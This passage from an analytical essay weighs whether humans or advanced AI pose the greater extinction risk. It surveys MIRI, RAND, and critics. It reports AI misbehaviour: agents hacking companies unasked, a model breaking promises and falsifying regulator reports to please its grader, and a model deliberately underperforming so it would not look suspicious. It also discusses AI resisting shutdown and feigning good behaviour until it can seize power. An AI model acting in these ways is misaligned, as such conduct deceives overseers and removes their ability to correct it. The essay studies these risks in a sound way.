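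Swoboda and colleagues see some merit in that answer, but they think it makes the argument trivial. If every counterexample involves frailty, then every harm any technology has ever done was due to frailty, and we no longer learn anything about AI from step 1. To fix this, the defender has to name the particular failings that need correcting. One could easily be that companies are building superintelligence without understanding how they might lose control of it, and correcting that would require the same research that is unnecessary according to the conclusion.

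Step 2 may also be too hopeful. Some scholars argue that people can't monitor an AI as capable as they are. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If experts can be this wrong, a plan that depends on making everybody wiser looks weak. People usually correct their failings after something goes wrong, but with a superintelligence they might get only one chance.

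These objections defeat the conclusion about resources, but they don't settle whether people are more likely than AI to cause a disaster, which is what Hiltzik and Franzen mainly care about. The answer depends on whether an AI could have dangerous aims of its own, whether misuse will come first, and whether it matters that a person is behind everything an AI does.

### Could an AI have aims that nobody gave it?

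Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the idea that AI systems will "grow their own goals" without human direction, and dismisses as preposterous the idea that they would decide to exterminate humanity as a nuisance. On this view, an AI is a tool, possibly a powerful one, but it has no hunger, fear or ambition, so any purpose it serves must come from a person.

The usual reply is that developers don't choose everything a system learns to pursue. They train a language model by repeatedly making tiny adjustments to billions of numbers so that it scores better on some measure, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. This process can strengthen any habit that raises the score, including habits the developers never thought of. In 2016, for instance, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and chose to reward it for points. The program learned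 to circle and hit the same few targets without ever finishing the race, although nobody had intended it to do so.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists this among the reasons to expect very capable systems to act as if they had goals. Another is that such systems would be worth a lot of money, since customers would rather buy a program that gets a job done than one that has to be told each step. Grace set out these reasons to look for flaws in them, and they are arguments rather than measurements. The boat example shows that training can produce an aim nobody intended, but it isn't evidence that training would produce a lethal one.

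People who fear loss of control usually argue that an odd aim could become lethal through what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental goals, meaning things that are useful for almost any purpose. A system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, and it can usually do the task better with more money and computing power. An AI could therefore resist being shut down without hating anyone, as long as it had a task, the ability to plan, and enough power to make its resistance matter.

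Hiltzik argues that the hacking episodes of 2026 look like rebellion only because of how people have described them. In his view, the systems were still under the control of their handlers, who had encouraged the behaviour and then "taken their eyes off the ball". He reports that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards that would have stopped its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because it wanted to see what would happen. Other hacks seem to have occurred after managers left systems running unattended. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the people who failed to design safe tests.

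Even if all this is true, switching off the safeguards explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they tried to break in. As Marks pointed out, nobody had asked Anthropic's models to hack anyone either. If Hiltzik and Marks are both right, careless people created the conditions and the systems then did something nobody wanted. The episodes support both of them up to a point, but they are weak evidence about extinction either way, since the systems did limited damage and people were able to stop them.

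Franzen, by contrast, can imagine an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, but he believes that such an intelligent system would see the worth of humanity. Here he confuses understanding a value with sharing it. A skilled fraudster may understand what an elderly victim cares about better than her own children do, and use that knowledge to steal from her. A superintelligence might be kind, but its intelligence alone gives little reason to expect it.

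Franzen also thinks people could fight back with other, equally powerful AI systems that were on humanity's side. That hope is more practical, but it depends on someone having worked out how to keep such systems there, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for doing this with a superintelligence.

A third reason for calm is that a superintelligence would need people. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* treats extinction by a rogue superintelligence as unlikely, though not impossible. In Swoboda and colleagues' summary of the reasoning, AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and data centres much as humans depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve us until machines could run the whole economy. They think this underestimates a superintelligence, which could, for example, make money on financial markets and persuade people to supply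 whatever it lacked. But it would still need those people alive, which is a good reason to doubt that a rogue AI would kill everyone early on. That reason would weaken as companies automated more of the work.

### Does misuse come first?

Misuse can become dangerous sooner than AI acting on its own, because an AI that is good at just one dangerous task can help a murderer, even if it has no aims of its own and couldn't outwit the whole world. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected a long series of less intelligent and less belligerent machines before any superintelligent and hostile one. Schneier concluded that new security risks would appear well before the most extreme machines did. An article in Noema similarly treats mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI as a real possibility. People in Zaporizhzhia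 have already died because of how others used AI.

But the danger that comes first may not be the one that causes human extinction. Lazar and colleagues said that a rogue human was the more likely source of "whatever harms" a rogue AI might cause. This is easy to believe of fraud, sabotage or a local massacre, but extinction demands far more of the attacker. An AI that could help somebody overcome every obstacle to killing eight billion people would have to be extraordinarily capable, and by then it might also be dangerous without a human accomplice. People might therefore be able to use AI to cause small disasters long before AI could cause them alone, but that gap could be short for extinction.

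Smaller disasters also give people a chance to react. After a first AI-assisted attack, governments could restrict the models involved and watch the laboratories that sell custom genes. If Schneier is right, there will be early warnings of loss of control too, and the hacks of 2026 may be among them. Nobody knows whether the later stages would be as easy to notice and survive as the early ones.

To cause human extinction deliberately, someone misusing AI would have to want everyone dead and be willing to die too. Such people must be very rare. A blackmailer needs a victim who can pay, and a general usually wants a country left to govern, so neither would gain from a weapon that killed everybody, including themselves and their families. Even the cult Aum Shinrikyo meant its own members to live.

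The rarity of people who want to kill everyone protects us less as dangerous skills spread. If one person in ten million wanted to, a figure used here only for illustration, there would be about 800 such people worldwide. If only 10,000 people knew how to make a dangerous germ, and they were no more murderous than anyone else, the chance that even one of them was among the 800 would be about one in a thousand. If AI gave everyone that knowledge, all 800 could try. This is the best reason to take seriously the risk that someone will deliberately cause human extinction. It may also help explain why the Lancet Commission put the malicious use of AI alongside nuclear war.

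A person who tried to cause human extinction could still fail, because it is hard for any engineered disease to kill everyone. Hiltzik cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that nuclear weapons, engineered germs and tampering with the climate would each need human action to threaten extinction, and that anyone who attempted it would have to overcome "significant constraints". He uses this to argue that AI won't kill us by itself. But the same constraints would hinder a person using AI, so the study also counts against extinction by misuse.

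### Does everything trace back to a person?

Hiltzik's broadest claim is that everything people attribute to an AI "boils down at some level to human activity". He applies this to the successes attributed to AI as well as the crimes. When OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, a mathematician who had been working on it with an OpenAI tool essentially accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied this, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from his group's use of its products had helped to improve its models. A biologist in Copenhagen made a similar complaint about an enzyme that Anthropic said Claude had discovered. He said his team had already found the pattern and had revealed it to Claude while using it as a tool. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations.

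These disputes are about credit. If the complaints are right, people supplied important ideas, but it doesn't follow that people did the rest of the work or could have predicted what the system would do with those ideas.

Hiltzik's statement is true as a general claim, because people design the chips, choose the training data and switch the system on. But it would be just as true if a superintelligence escaped and killed everyone, because people would have built that too. The statement is therefore relevant to who deserves the blame, but not to whether misuse or loss of control is more likely.

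The drones over Zaporizhzhia show the difference on a small scale. People chose what the software should look for and launched the attack, but nobody could correct the drones once they were on their way. Although an investigator could trace every part of the event to a human decision, that would not have helped the three people running for shelter.

Hiltzik also makes the more useful and testable claim that people can control AI systems "if they bother to do so". If this is true of today's systems, stricter testing, closer supervision and penalties for carelessness would have prevented the hacks. Hiltzik and Hubinger disagree about whether it will be true of much more capable systems, and blaming the engineers for this year's failures doesn't settle that.

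### What to do about it

Lazar and colleagues wanted people to focus on existing AI systems, their immediate successors and the institutions around them. They called for precautions against new dangers and more say for the groups that had been pointing out AI's harms for years. They also wanted the public to decide whether anyone should build "god-like" AI at all. They thought extreme risks should be part of the conversation but not dominate it. Despite his doubts about extinction, Franzen sees great value in international agreements and cooperation between companies on AI security.

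Much of this would also help prevent loss of control. The New York City Council's proposal for outside checks before deployment could catch a model that helps people make weapons or one that doesn't follow its instructions. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for criminals to steal a model, and might make it harder for a model to escape from the company's control.

*The real AI nightmare*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, warned that people should be more afraid of AI that does what humans want than of AI that doesn't. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was a false choice, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will be put to good use if nobody can guarantee anything about its behaviour.

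Philosophers have had a more technical version of the same dispute. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini proposed building AI from "language agents", programs that keep their goals and plans in ordinary language. Yum responded that there is "a broader conflict between alignment risk and misuse risk". He reasoned that if researchers learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, malicious people will be able to rely on them too, and the research could do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns but replied that the proposal's central claim was that language agents make a catastrophe from loss of control less likely.

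Yum's worry is strongest if an aligned AI is one that obeys whoever is using it. Developers can instead train a system to refuse certain requests from anybody, such as requests for help making a germ weapon. These refusals protect people from malicious users without making the system harder to switch off. They offer less protection against the developers, or a government that controls them, because they can retrain the system to comply.

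The sharpest disagreement about policy may be among the people who think humans are the danger. Those who fear terrorists will want to restrict the most capable models to a few well-guarded groups, while those who fear tyrants or monopolies will object to that concentration of power and may want to spread the technology widely. Guarding against loss of control over AI usually means relying on a small number of closely supervised developers, which suits people worried about terrorists much better than people worried about tyrants or monopolies.

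Extinction risk and AI's present harms compete less for money and attention than many critics suppose. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Interest in those harms had held steady or grown while the extinction debate spread. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

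Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks for now, and that measures to protect humanity will become necessary as AI approaches human-level ability across the board. This is sensible if AI approaches that level slowly and visibly, and if the measures don't take long to develop. Hubinger, given his estimate for the next ten years, would presumably say that the protective work has to be done now.

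## The view that advanced AI is the larger threat

Someone can think advanced AI is the most likely cause of human extinction while also believing that nuclear war is more likely than an AI takeover and that criminals will misuse AI long before any AI acts alone. This is because a war or a terrorist attack would probably leave survivors, whereas a superintelligence that people could no longer correct might kill everyone.

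The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025).

Many scientists hold a milder version of this view. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Hinton, Bengio and other researchers, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems as well as malicious use. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reviewed the argument and wrote that, given certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals.

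People who hold this view expect companies to build AI systems more capable than any person. They argue that training will leave those systems with aims their makers didn't intend, and that almost any aim gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid correction. On this view, if the system is capable enough, people will fail to correct it and will then die, either because it kills them deliberately or because it changes the world in ways they can't survive.

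### Systems more capable than people

MIRI's *The Problem* gives several reasons to think that AI won't stop improving once it matches humans. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the best professionals at the board game Go to never losing one. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. They would get through about two hundred years of thinking every week.

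Go is a favourable example, because the rules never change and a program can play millions of games against itself. A new medicine or weapon usually needs experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI accepts this, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times faster. But MIRI expects a superintelligence to plan carefully and test little, as the designers of space probes do. That would save some time, but nobody knows how much.

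MIRI also expects AI systems to improve themselves, with each improvement making the next one easier. The legal scholar Peter Salib, who co-wrote AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), has argued that an AI might not want to improve itself, because it could not be sure that a more powerful successor would share its aims. Human developers face the same problem. This concern might restrain an AI that was already free to choose, but it is less reassuring about an AI doing research on its developers' orders, because they could train it to cooperate.

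### Aims that nobody chose

Developers train AI systems rather than writing rules for them, so they can't simply put in the right aims. In a television interview quoted by MIRI, Hinton said designing a learning algorithm was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution", and that nobody really understands how the resulting networks do what they do.

Developers might give an AI a goal with consequences they did not foresee, or they might pick a good goal and fail to get it into the system. MIRI thinks the second problem is more basic, and illustrates it with human appetites. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI's aims might likewise match its makers' wishes throughout training, then stop matching them once it could do things that the training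 had never covered.

Language models don't fit this picture very well. As AI Frontiers pointed out, they learn mainly by imitating human writing, and they seem to have picked up vaguely human aims. But the newer "reasoning" models go through a second phase of training, which rewards them for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. Board-game programs learned in a similar way, and some play in ways that people find incomprehensible. The more companies rely on this second phase, the less reassuring it is that the models first learned from human writing.

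Recent experiments suggest that the second phase can give a model an aim nobody intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. The researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

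Højmark and colleagues distinguished reward-seeking from following the developers by changing what the model believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. Both then did the same tasks. A model that followed its developers would do what the leadership preferred each time, and a reward-seeker would do what the grader preferred. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted.

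They first used choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They compared four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The change was specific to the grader, since the later versions behaved much like the earlier ones when, for example, the documents left the grader out and set users against the leadership.

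The next test was of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

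The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read the documents, so reading them did not teach it to deceive. They showed that it would nearly always keep its promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like that could pass an honesty test and still deceive people whenever it thought nobody was grading for honesty.

The experiments were limited to one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short and simple. In two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase in reward-seeking was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before they got reliable results, so if the method found nothing in another model, it would be hard to know why. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the results don't show how often the public version of o3 would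 have behaved this way.

Within those limits, this is good evidence that training can produce an aim its designers did not choose, and that more training can strengthen it. It also suggests that penalising bad behaviour, the usual remedy, may be less reliable than it looks, because it might teach a reward-seeking model only what the grader now marks down. It does not show that the aim would be lethal, since breaking a promise to finish some code is far from aiming to seize power.

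Other models have behaved in similar ways. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos once gained access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Outside tests, AI systems have also done harmful things that nobody asked them to do.

### Why an odd aim could cost people control

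In *Instrumental Convergence*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Bostrom's instrumental goals to fuel, which almost every driver needs, wherever they are going. They can't say what a superintelligence would ultimately pursue, but they expect it to seek survival, energy, better technology and more direct control over events. They see the issue as indifference rather than malice.

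Attempts to correct the system would be one more obstacle. If developers retrained it to pursue something else, it would probably never achieve its old aim, so a system that planned ahead would have a reason to prevent the retraining. In MIRI's example, an AI has to move a ball up a hill. A wall in the way is an obstacle, and so is a person who stands in the way or wants to change the AI's goal.

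Yudkowsky and Soares think that the prospect of rivals would give a superintelligence a reason to act quickly. A company that had built one could soon build another with different aims, and the first would then have to share the world's resources or fight for them. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that several superintelligences might form a coalition rather than keep one another in check, as some people hope. The members would then all have the same reason to stop people from building more.

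The comparison with fuel also shows where the argument is weakest. Drivers need petrol, but most buy it rather than take it by force. An AI could likewise find resources useful and still conclude that seizing them was too risky, or that it already had enough. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who examined Bostrom's version of the argument in 2024. He found "grains of truth" in it, but thought that people who called catastrophe the default outcome were greatly overstating their case.

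Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that a superintelligence would be strong enough to take what it needed at little risk, and that at least one of its aims would be open-ended, meaning that more resources would always serve it better. They expect it to have a great many strange aims, so it would be surprising if every one of them had a limit. Even an aim with a limit might not be safe. Bostrom imagined an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. Because it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, it turns the whole solar system into equipment for checking. No language model behaves remotely like this, but the example shows how hard it is to write down an aim that a powerful system could satisfy and then stop pursuing.

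People would have the best chance of correcting such a system early on, while they could still switch it off. But a system that understood its position would have every reason to behave well during that period. MIRI thinks the strategy of acting nice until a chance comes along is so obvious that even fairly unintelligent people can manage it. By the time the danger became visible, the economy might depend on AI so heavily that few governments would want to turn it off. A cautious company could stop its own work, but its competitors might carry on.

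This part of the argument is hard to test, because a safe AI and a dangerous one that is waiting to act would both behave well. But less capable systems would probably make mistakes that reveal their intentions. Researchers can look for such mistakes and compare how a model behaves when it thinks it is being graded with how it behaves otherwise. If much more capable models passed such tests year after year, people who expect a takeover by default should become less confident.

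### How people would die

MIRI describes two ways an AI might kill people. It might do so deliberately because they could threaten it, above all by building a rival. Or it might have no interest in people and use up things they need. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

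In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that wanted energy would not spare us just because the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system and the AI could get nearly all of its energy from the sun. An AI that captured the sun's light would leave the Earth dark, and a completely indifferent one would have no reason to stop at the sun when it could also take the energy stored in living things.

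A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* accepted that a takeover could easily kill billions of people but disputed that it almost certainly would. The commenter wanted Soares to work out how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. If the gain were small, even a slight concern for people might save them. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that people might live if the AI cared about them a little, perhaps because of some deal. An AI that ruled the solar system could leave humans one planet and give up very little.

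A superintelligence might also keep people alive because they were useful. Economists have long known that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one, even if it is better at everything. MIRI replies that this no longer protects the weaker party when the stronger one can gain more by taking what the weaker one has. People need food, land and energy, and a superintelligence might be able to use those resources to run machines that did the same work better.

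These answers matter because humanity would not be extinct if an AI took over but kept a few million people on a reserve forever. People who are confident that a misaligned superintelligence would take power can therefore be much less confident that it would kill everyone.

### A hazard and an adversary

In June 2022 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended a paper by Yudkowsky on Twitter. One of his followers replied that a third world war was probably the bigger risk at the moment. Buterin answered, as quoted in Slashdot's *Are Unfriendly AI the Biggest Risk to Humanity?* (2022), that a really bad war might kill one or two billion people, mostly by disrupting food supplies, but would not wipe out humanity, while a bad AI "could truly kill off humanity for good."

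His figure for the war is low, since the worst simulations of nuclear winter put deaths above five billion. But some people survive even in those simulations, so his main point does not depend on the figure. The follower was probably asking which disaster was more likely to happen soon, and Buterin answered by comparing how close each would come to killing everyone. The risk of extinction depends on both. Suppose, for illustration, that a world war had a one-in-five chance of happening and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone if it did. The risk of extinction from war would be one in 5,000. An AI takeover with a one-in-fifty chance of happening and an even chance of killing everyone would carry a risk of one in a hundred. The takeover would be fifty times more likely than the war to cause extinction, even though the war would be ten times more likely to happen.

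The main reason for expecting a takeover to be so complete is that a superintelligence could respond to what people did, which warheads, soot and viruses can't do. A virus, for example, can't notice that an island has closed its harbour and look for another way in. Most of the reasons for thinking that someone would survive a war or a pandemic depend on nothing searching for the survivors, who would be far away, well hidden or lucky. A hostile superintelligence could search for them, and if one plan failed it could try another. MIRI adds that it would hide what it could do until it was ready to strike.

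Even an AI with no interest in survivors might not leave them alone for long. AISafety.info compares a superintelligence to a technological civilisation, whose growth is not "confined to a blast radius" and does not end when people become immune. Nuclear winter weakens as the soot falls, whereas a growing industry takes up more and more of the planet.

In one way, an adversary is preferable to a hazard such as a cloud of soot, because people can sometimes deter an adversary or make a deal with it. In an AI Frontiers essay, Salib suggests preparing for this by letting sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, so that they would have something to gain from peace. That could help if people and AI systems were roughly equal in strength, but it would help much less with an AI that had nothing to fear from breaking a contract.

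The comparison also depends on how capable the AI is. An AI agent that can break into a company's computers is already a minor adversary, but people have been able to stop it. To be deadlier than a nuclear war, an AI would have to outwit much of humanity, including people defending themselves with other AI systems.

### Would people have time to step in?

Many computer scientists who accept that a superintelligence is possible think people would see the danger coming. Blake Richards, a computer scientist at McGill University, and three colleagues wrote in Noema in 2023 that AI would have to pass several "natural checkpoints" before it could wipe us out. Since AI depends on people for its power and hardware, someone would first have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the repair of everything involved. Each major step would take a long time and give people a chance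 to intervene.

They described other checkpoints too. If governments began building AI-controlled weapons of mass destruction, everyone should sound the alarm, whether or not the AI was superintelligent. If AI's demand for energy became dangerous, people could refuse to build more data centres. Richards and colleagues also considered that an AI might trick people into doing the building for it. They thought the best defence was to deal with the manipulation that already happens, much as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

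Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, doubts that AI will have independent aims. According to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, he argues that every AI system works towards goals that people have given it, and that when one goes wrong, the fault usually lies in those goals. He gives the example of the boat-racing program, which he says was exploiting a loophole in the rewards its designers had set up and could be reprogrammed. He also thinks an AI in a data centre could not take over the physical world without robots, factories and energy. He adds that AI consists of many separate applications, each subject to its own laws and institutions, rather than a single thing.

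Yann LeCun has argued for years that people's desire to dominate comes from their evolution as social animals, not from their intelligence, and that an AI would not have it unless someone built it in. He expects engineers to make AI safer step by step, as they did with jet engines.

Mueller is right about the boat, but Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with him. They fear that an extremely capable system will pursue a flawed goal as single-mindedly as the boat collected points. They don't think it would have to come alive or rebel to do this, and it wouldn't need a desire to dominate either. LeCun's point counts against the idea that AI will seek power for its own sake, but not against the idea that it will seek power as a means to its goal.

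The main disagreement is about whether people will be able to fix the flaw. They could fix the boat program because it did not represent the possibility that anyone might change it. Developers also routinely correct today's language models through further training, but the experiments on o3 give some reason to fear that such training could improve a model's behaviour during tests while leaving its underlying aim in place. LeCun's comparison has a similar weakness. Engineers could learn from jet engines that failed because the world survived every crash, but nobody could learn from an AI failure that caused human extinction.

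The checkpoints are a better reason for hope, since a company could hardly build automated mines and factories in secret. But an AI's dependence on people protects better against extinction than against loss of control. An AI could take power first and keep people working for it, as human conquerors have usually done, while it built machines to replace them. Most of the checkpoints would then come too late for people to use them. They also work only if somebody is willing to stop. Automated factories make money, and each one would look like progress to the company that opened it. In 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies called for a slowdown and the American president resisted, so people can notice a warning sign without agreeing to act on it.

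According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open three questions on which their conclusion depends: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists, including how much time people would have. If there were a long period in which AI systems were dangerous but beatable, people could learn from their mistakes. Richards and colleagues expect such a period, but MIRI does not.

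### Is killing everyone too hard?

The other main objection is that even a very capable AI would struggle to kill every human. AISafety.info quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who called this perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction by AI. The most detailed study of the question is the RAND study that Hiltzik cited, published in May 2025.

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse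 of civilisation as extinction.

The RAND researchers examined three ways an AI might try to cause human extinction, the first of which was nuclear war. They concluded that some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction by this route, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

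The researchers were less sure about engineered diseases. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off, or kill them in some other way. The researchers could not determine whether engineered diseases were a likely extinction risk, but said they "cannot rule out the possibility".

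The third was deliberate interference with the climate. The researchers thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and someone who secretly released enough of them might make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute.

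This last result also gives some support to the view that humanity could destroy itself without AI. A secret campaign to overheat the planet is one of the few human-only threats that might leave no survivors. But it would require a large industrial operation and people who wanted everyone dead, including themselves.

In all three scenarios, the researchers concluded, extinction was plausible only if someone or something was trying to bring it about. An AI would need four things to succeed:

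- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it were dead.

Vermeer thinks an AI would need all four of these to succeed, and that someone could plausibly build an AI that had them, "perhaps even unintentionally". The study is much less reassuring than people sometimes make it sound, because it found only one route that AI could not plausibly use and did not rule out the other two.

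The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It asked why a superintelligence should limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. The question is fair, but the objection can't be refuted, because no list of failed methods could rule out one that nobody has thought of. One reader told the group it should have given at least one concrete example of its own.

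The Observatory's second point is stronger. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI might need to show only that resistance was hopeless, and could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone who remained. On this view, RAND studied the hardest way to cause extinction, which is to kill a free and alert population directly.

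The history of the occupation partly supports this. Once the Nazis controlled the Netherlands, they murdered about three-quarters of the Jews there, far more people than had died in the bombing. But Germany also had a large army across the border, and an AI would need something that frightened people as much. The occupation ended because armies from outside defeated Germany, and if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to defeat it.

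RAND and MIRI also disagree about whether an AI would have to intend to cause extinction. That aim is the first item on RAND's list, whereas MIRI thinks indifference would be enough. Both could be right, because RAND considered an AI that sets off a particular disaster, while MIRI has in mind one that already runs the world and keeps building. MIRI suggests that waste heat from such an AI's industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

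People now use energy at roughly one six-thousandth of the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight. If a source such as nuclear fusion allowed energy use to keep doubling, the waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight after about thirteen doublings, and almost the whole planet would be lethally hot. With a doubling every 25 years, this would take more than three centuries. For it to happen in a few months, energy use would have to double every week or two, and no human industry has grown nearly that fast. Bacteria multiply much faster, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microbes largely because they could do the same, but nobody has shown that these could supply a whole industry. Death by side effect is therefore physically possible, but probably not as quick as MIRI suggests unless the AI first invents technology far beyond ours.

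Vermeer and MIRI draw opposite policy conclusions. Vermeer opposes halting AI because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain. He would reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for new diseases and fund AI safety research, all of which would help even if AI never turned against humans. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", a system for tracking specialised AI chips and shutting down the most advanced projects everywhere at once. It also wants them to keep superintelligence banned until researchers know how to align it.

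## What counts as the cause when people build the AI

Vermeer and MIRI disagree about whether an AI would have to want us dead, but both assume that people would have built it. Some writers conclude that "humans or AI" is a false choice. They argue that an AI catastrophe would also be human-caused, because people build the systems, race one another to build them faster and decide how far to trust them. In *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, Galbraith (2026) asked whether the companies that warn about their own models should have to deal with the danger. Unlike the argument from human frailty, the view that people would be a cause doesn't imply that anyone can neglect loss of control, and someone who holds it can fear a superintelligence as much as Yudkowsky does.

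People already trust machines too much in smaller matters. Malik (2023), in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, describes the arrest of Randal Quran Reid in Georgia for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. A facial-recognition program had wrongly identified him as the thief, but the police treated the match as good enough to arrest him. People also choose what an AI is for. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*, complains that everyone asks how to align AI with human values, but almost nobody asks who chooses those values.

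### Racing is a human decision

Taylor (2026), in *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?*, wonders why people would race to build something that might kill them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that if the United States races China to superintelligence, it might lose, it might start a war that turns nuclear, or both countries might lose control of the AI, in which case it would hardly matter who won.

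Some people think racing to build AI makes loss of control more likely, because a powerful AI is quicker and easier to build if nobody worries about safety. Developers in a race have less time for alignment research and take money and staff away from it. They keep secrets, so outsiders can't judge the risks, and they find it harder to cooperate on safety. If the least careful developer finishes first, the others' caution may not help much. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, and some of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns.

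Fear of extinction might not stop people from racing to build AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two companies are racing. The winner gains 10 and the loser gains nothing. Whoever wins, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 1,000, an average loss of 50. The winner can therefore expect 10 − 50 = −40, and the loser 0 − 50 = −50. Winning is better by 10, and would be even if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, because the expected loss is the same for both companies.

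This "cancellation effect" assumes that somebody will build the AI anyway. If both companies held back, each would get 0, which is much better than −40. The catastrophe cancels out when a company compares winning with losing, but it still matters when the companies compare racing with agreeing not to race.

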